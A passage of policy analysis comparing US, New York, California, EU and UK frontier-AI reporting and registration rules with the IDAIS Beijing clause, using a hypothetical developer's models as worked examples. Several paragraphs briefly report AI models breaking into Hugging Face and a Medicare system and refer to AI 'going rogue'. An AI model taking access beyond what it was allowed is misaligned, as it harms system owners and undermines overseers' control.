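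## What the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom did

No official US, EU or UK text is known to mention the IDAIS statements or repeat the Beijing statement's wording, though a full search of their records might find a reference. In China, the CnAISDA initiative does repeat some of that wording.

The clearest acknowledgement is in a 2025 report on AI governance by the ITU, a UN agency. The ITU names the Ditchley statement and the Beijing dialogue, and lists model registration among the subjects of such talks. It also claims that the statements "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but doesn't identify the negotiations. The claim is hard to believe for registration, since no agreement between governments so far includes it.

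AGORA marks the IDAIS statement from Oxford as "enacted" on 31 October 2023, but that is only the day the signatories published it. The American, European and British rules are therefore parallel measures, or policies against the proposal, even where their wording is close to the statement's.

### The federal reporting duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day before the Oxford statement appeared, so the order can't be a response to it. It required developers of certain "dual-use foundation models" (general-purpose models that could also do serious harm) to report regularly to the government. The reports had to cover training, security, safety tests, and who owned and held the model's parameters, according to Covington & Burling's *September 2024 Developments Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2024).

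The duty applied above 10²⁶ FLOP until the Commerce Department set its own threshold. The department proposed one on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice statement. The timing was another coincidence, since such a rule takes months to draft and this one carried out an instruction in the order.

The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold and also covered the owners of large computing clusters. A cluster counted if its theoretical top speed exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. The proposal dropped the order's condition that the machines be in one place, so a company could no longer stay below the cluster threshold by spreading its chips over several connected buildings.

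The two thresholds fit together fairly well. A cluster exactly on the line, running at 40% of its top speed, would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. Larkfield's cluster for Heron, the imaginary successor to Osprey, has a top speed of roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ at the same rate of use. Larkfield would not have had to report the cluster, but it would have had to report Heron's training run.

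This was the closest the United States came to the Beijing clause. The reports covered training runs as well as models, began before release, and would have told officials who held a model's parameters. But the duty was only to notify, and it did not create a register. More importantly, it gave the department no power to stop a model it found alarming.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. The Commerce Department had not finalized its rule by then and is not known to have done so since. The revocation in effect went against the IDAIS proposal, but there is no sign that the White House had the proposal in mind.

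### State laws that list companies

California's first attempt to go further than the order failed. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed testing, reporting and security duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, three weeks after the Venice meeting. According to Covington & Burling, he objected to the thresholds in particular, because smaller, specialised models could be "equally or even more dangerous" and the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

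Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers of frontier models in California have had to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits. The Paypers mentions no registration duty in either law.

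New York has a registration requirement for frontier AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September the state announced that registration would open in November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state's online portal was running by 30 November 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same date as the registration deadline.

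The duty falls on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and whose group revenue was above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. Each must file a disclosure statement with a new office called DIGIT, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains the text of the duty, and under it Larkfield's statement would look roughly like this:

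| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Larkfield Ltd, and every other name it trades under |
| Addresses | Head office and each office in New York |
| Owners | Everyone with 5% or more of the company, because it is privately held, and certain former owners |
| Contacts | Three people who answer questions from DIGIT and other authorities |

New York registers developers rather than models, so the file does not include Osprey or Heron, or how many models Larkfield has, how large they are or what they can do. The public will see only a list of the companies that have filed, without the contacts.

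This could change without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT might use those words to ask for a list of models, although a company could argue that the legislature meant only the kind of information the statute names.

The duty starts early. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement, so it has to file before training there. This resembles the Carnegie proposal to make unregistered models unlawful, and it reads almost like a licence. But the section gives DIGIT no grounds for turning a statement down. The penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue at which the duty begins. (The Act has heavier penalties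 of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other failures such as not reporting an incident.)

The revenue condition exempts little-known developers, the ones a register would most help officials find. Suppose Larkfield has raised billions from investors but sells only $400 million of services a year. New York counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, so Larkfield's Heron, at 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a frontier model. Larkfield must publish a report on Heron when it releases the model, and must report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to register.

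Under other parts of the Act, the state learns more about the models themselves. Large developers must send DIGIT a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which would include unreleased ones. McKernon and colleagues' design has no such entry. The summary is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. If the law had applied in 2026, the summary for April to June would have been due on 30 July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

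Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. By comparison, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. But the Act is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, so DIGIT might decide that a break-in at a statistics portal isn't a critical safety incident.

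According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the legislature's first version of the act, from June 2025, also covered a smaller model if its developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling it from a frontier model. That clause would have covered some of the distilled models that fall below a computation threshold. The final definition, according to Mondaq, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

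None of this gives New York a way to withdraw a dangerous model, but Hochul has said that the state could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In September 2026 this was an idea for later legislation or rules, and the office that would presumably enforce it had just hired its first full-time employee.

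### Voluntary measures in Washington

The federal government has discouraged state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". If an agency won such a case against New York, the duty to register could disappear. The state had still opened its portal by November 2026. New York has left some room for a federal standard, since its office can approve federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

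A second order followed in June 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, describes its main measure, a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order is mostly about cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. Officials may learn more about a participating company's model this way than from a register entry, because they can test the model themselves. But they would not see Osprey until months after its training began, and would never see a model that Larkfield kept for its own use.

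In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan 269-page discussion draft that would be more binding if enacted. GCSP reports that it would set a compute threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP for the most powerful systems. Lawmakers were still discussing it in early July 2026, and a threshold alone doesn't show that they intend to create a register.

The White House accord of September 2026 is no more binding than the June order. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and CNA reports that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The Oxford signatories had also wanted outside auditors, but as a legal requirement. The accord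 does not cover companies that choose not to sign, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to find out who is building what.

As of November 2026, no known federal law requires a developer to tell the American government that it is training a frontier model. The only official American list will be New York's, which will list companies rather than models.

### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act is the law that most resembles the Beijing clause. Negotiators agreed its main terms in December 2023, about five weeks after the Oxford statement and three months before the Beijing one. No document connects the Act to the clause.

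The Act has special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model in the class on other grounds, such as how autonomous it is.

Article 52 sets out what happens next. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that its model will pass it, and must include the information that demonstrates this, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The words about knowing in advance matter because developers plan such runs ahead, as the Act's preamble also notes in DATUREX's *Recital 112*. Suppose Larkfield intends to sell Osprey in Europe:

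1. On 1 May the board approves a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield now knows that Osprey will pass the threshold.
2. By 15 May it must notify the Commission.
3. On 1 July training begins.
4. On 29 July, the twenty-ninth day, Osprey passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission hears about Osprey more than six weeks before training starts and ten weeks before the model crosses the threshold. This meets much of what the Beijing signatories wanted from the registration of training runs. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) likewise tells developers to notify the Commission when they know they are *developing* such a model.

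If Larkfield stays silent, the Commission can still designate Osprey once it finds out, and it has several ways of finding out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaint form, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Commission's enforcement work. Hadfield and colleagues' register lacked this kind of help in finding companies that avoid registering.

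European law also deals with copies more practically than the Oxford wording. Publishing Osprey's parameters would not free Larkfield from the duties, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. People who only run a copy don't have to file a notification. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model takes over the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Osprey, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a hundred thousand times what each of the 200 imaginary fine-tuners used.

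(The Act does contain something it calls registration, which is easy to mistake for the IDAIS proposal. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, must enter them in an EU database. What matters there is the use of the system, so a modest program that sorts job applications may need an entry. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.)

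### A list that is hard to find

The last step in the European Commission's *Article 52* would turn notification into something very like a public register. The Commission must ensure that a list of the models with systemic risk is published, and must keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets.

The provision has applied since 2 August 2025. In the autumn of 2026, no official copy of the list was easy to find, so the public couldn't readily use it to look up a model. The Commission does not appear to have named anyone who has notified it. It may have published a list somewhere obscure, or may still be deciding how much it can reveal.

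Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, which suggests that a full list would have dozens of entries. Some may be missing because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The later deadline can't explain any missing frontier models released since 2 August 2025.

The Commission certainly knows more than it has published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed its voluntary code of practice, and the Commission has discussed compliance with developers since 2025. But signing the code doesn't prove that a company has notified the Commission of a particular model. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) cited an official of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, as saying that larger developers were hesitant to share information.

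In late August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests for information on safety and security to companies, some of them Chinese. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and a request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. Judging by the number of replies, the Commission can identify many developers to contact.

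The list could also grow quickly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Experts and national governments had urged it to do so, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change.

### Power to withdraw a model

Notification in Europe comes with the "levers" that the Beijing signatories wanted. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, and to require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's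 turnover were €1 billion, it could be fined up to €30 million, compared with $365,000 for failing to register in New York for a year.

The Commission calls its discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. Even recalling a model would do little about open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a more awkward limit of the EU's AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and are sufficient for AI systems that go rogue. She has a point about models being prepared for the European market, since their developers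 must notify the Commission early. But a developer that intends to keep a model in-house could argue that it never has to notify anyone. The Beijing wording makes no exception for such models.

Enforcement also needs people. Forty of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). They can easily keep a list of a few dozen models, but they also have to read the risk assessments, follow up incidents and test models. In the autumn of 2026, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

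### Britain's missing bill

The United Kingdom hosted the first and fifth IDAIS meetings but has not legislated on frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, to look for suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026, so no such law would require a company training Osprey in London to tell a public authority. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a licensing scheme for Britain, but it remains a proposal.

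Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The institute may well learn more about a model's dangerous abilities than the Commission learns from a notification, but it depends on access that others can withhold. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories for a time from giving the institute early access to their models, lifting the block on 11 October 2026, CNA reports. During the block, the institute could still examine open-weight models like Kimi K3, but it needed the US government's consent as well as the company's to test a closed American model before its release.

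A British register would only partly solve that problem, because the American government could also object to companies registering with a foreign authority. But a company that wanted to sell its model in Britain would be legally required to register, and could weigh that duty against the objection.

### The regimes against the Beijing wording

The first row of the table gives the terms of the Beijing clause. The European Union's law is the most similar to them, and New York's, the only American law known to use registration, is much less similar.

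| Regime | What is declared, and to whom | Threshold | Timing | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing wording | Models and training runs, through domestic registration | "Certain compute or capability thresholds" | Not stated | "Levers to stem distribution and operation" | Proposal of March 2024 |
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | Training, holders of the parameters, security and test results, to the federal government | 10²⁶ FLOP; separate threshold for clusters | From planning onwards | None from the reports | Order revoked in January 2025; no final rule known |
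| California SB 53 | Safety framework, to the public; incidents, to the state | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 15 days | None known | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The company, its owners and contacts, to DIGIT | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | None from registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
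| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, with independent audits | Not compared here | Not compared here | None known | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US order of June 2026 | Early access to models, for federal agencies | "Covered frontier models" | Up to 30 days before release | None; voluntary | Agencies told to design the framework in June 2026 |
| White House accord | No register entry | None known | None known | None; voluntary | Signed in September 2026 |
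| EU AI Act | That a model passes the threshold, to the Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation on other grounds | Within two weeks of passing it or knowing that the model will | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing under a frontier AI law | None | None | None under such a law | No bill introduced by September 2026 |
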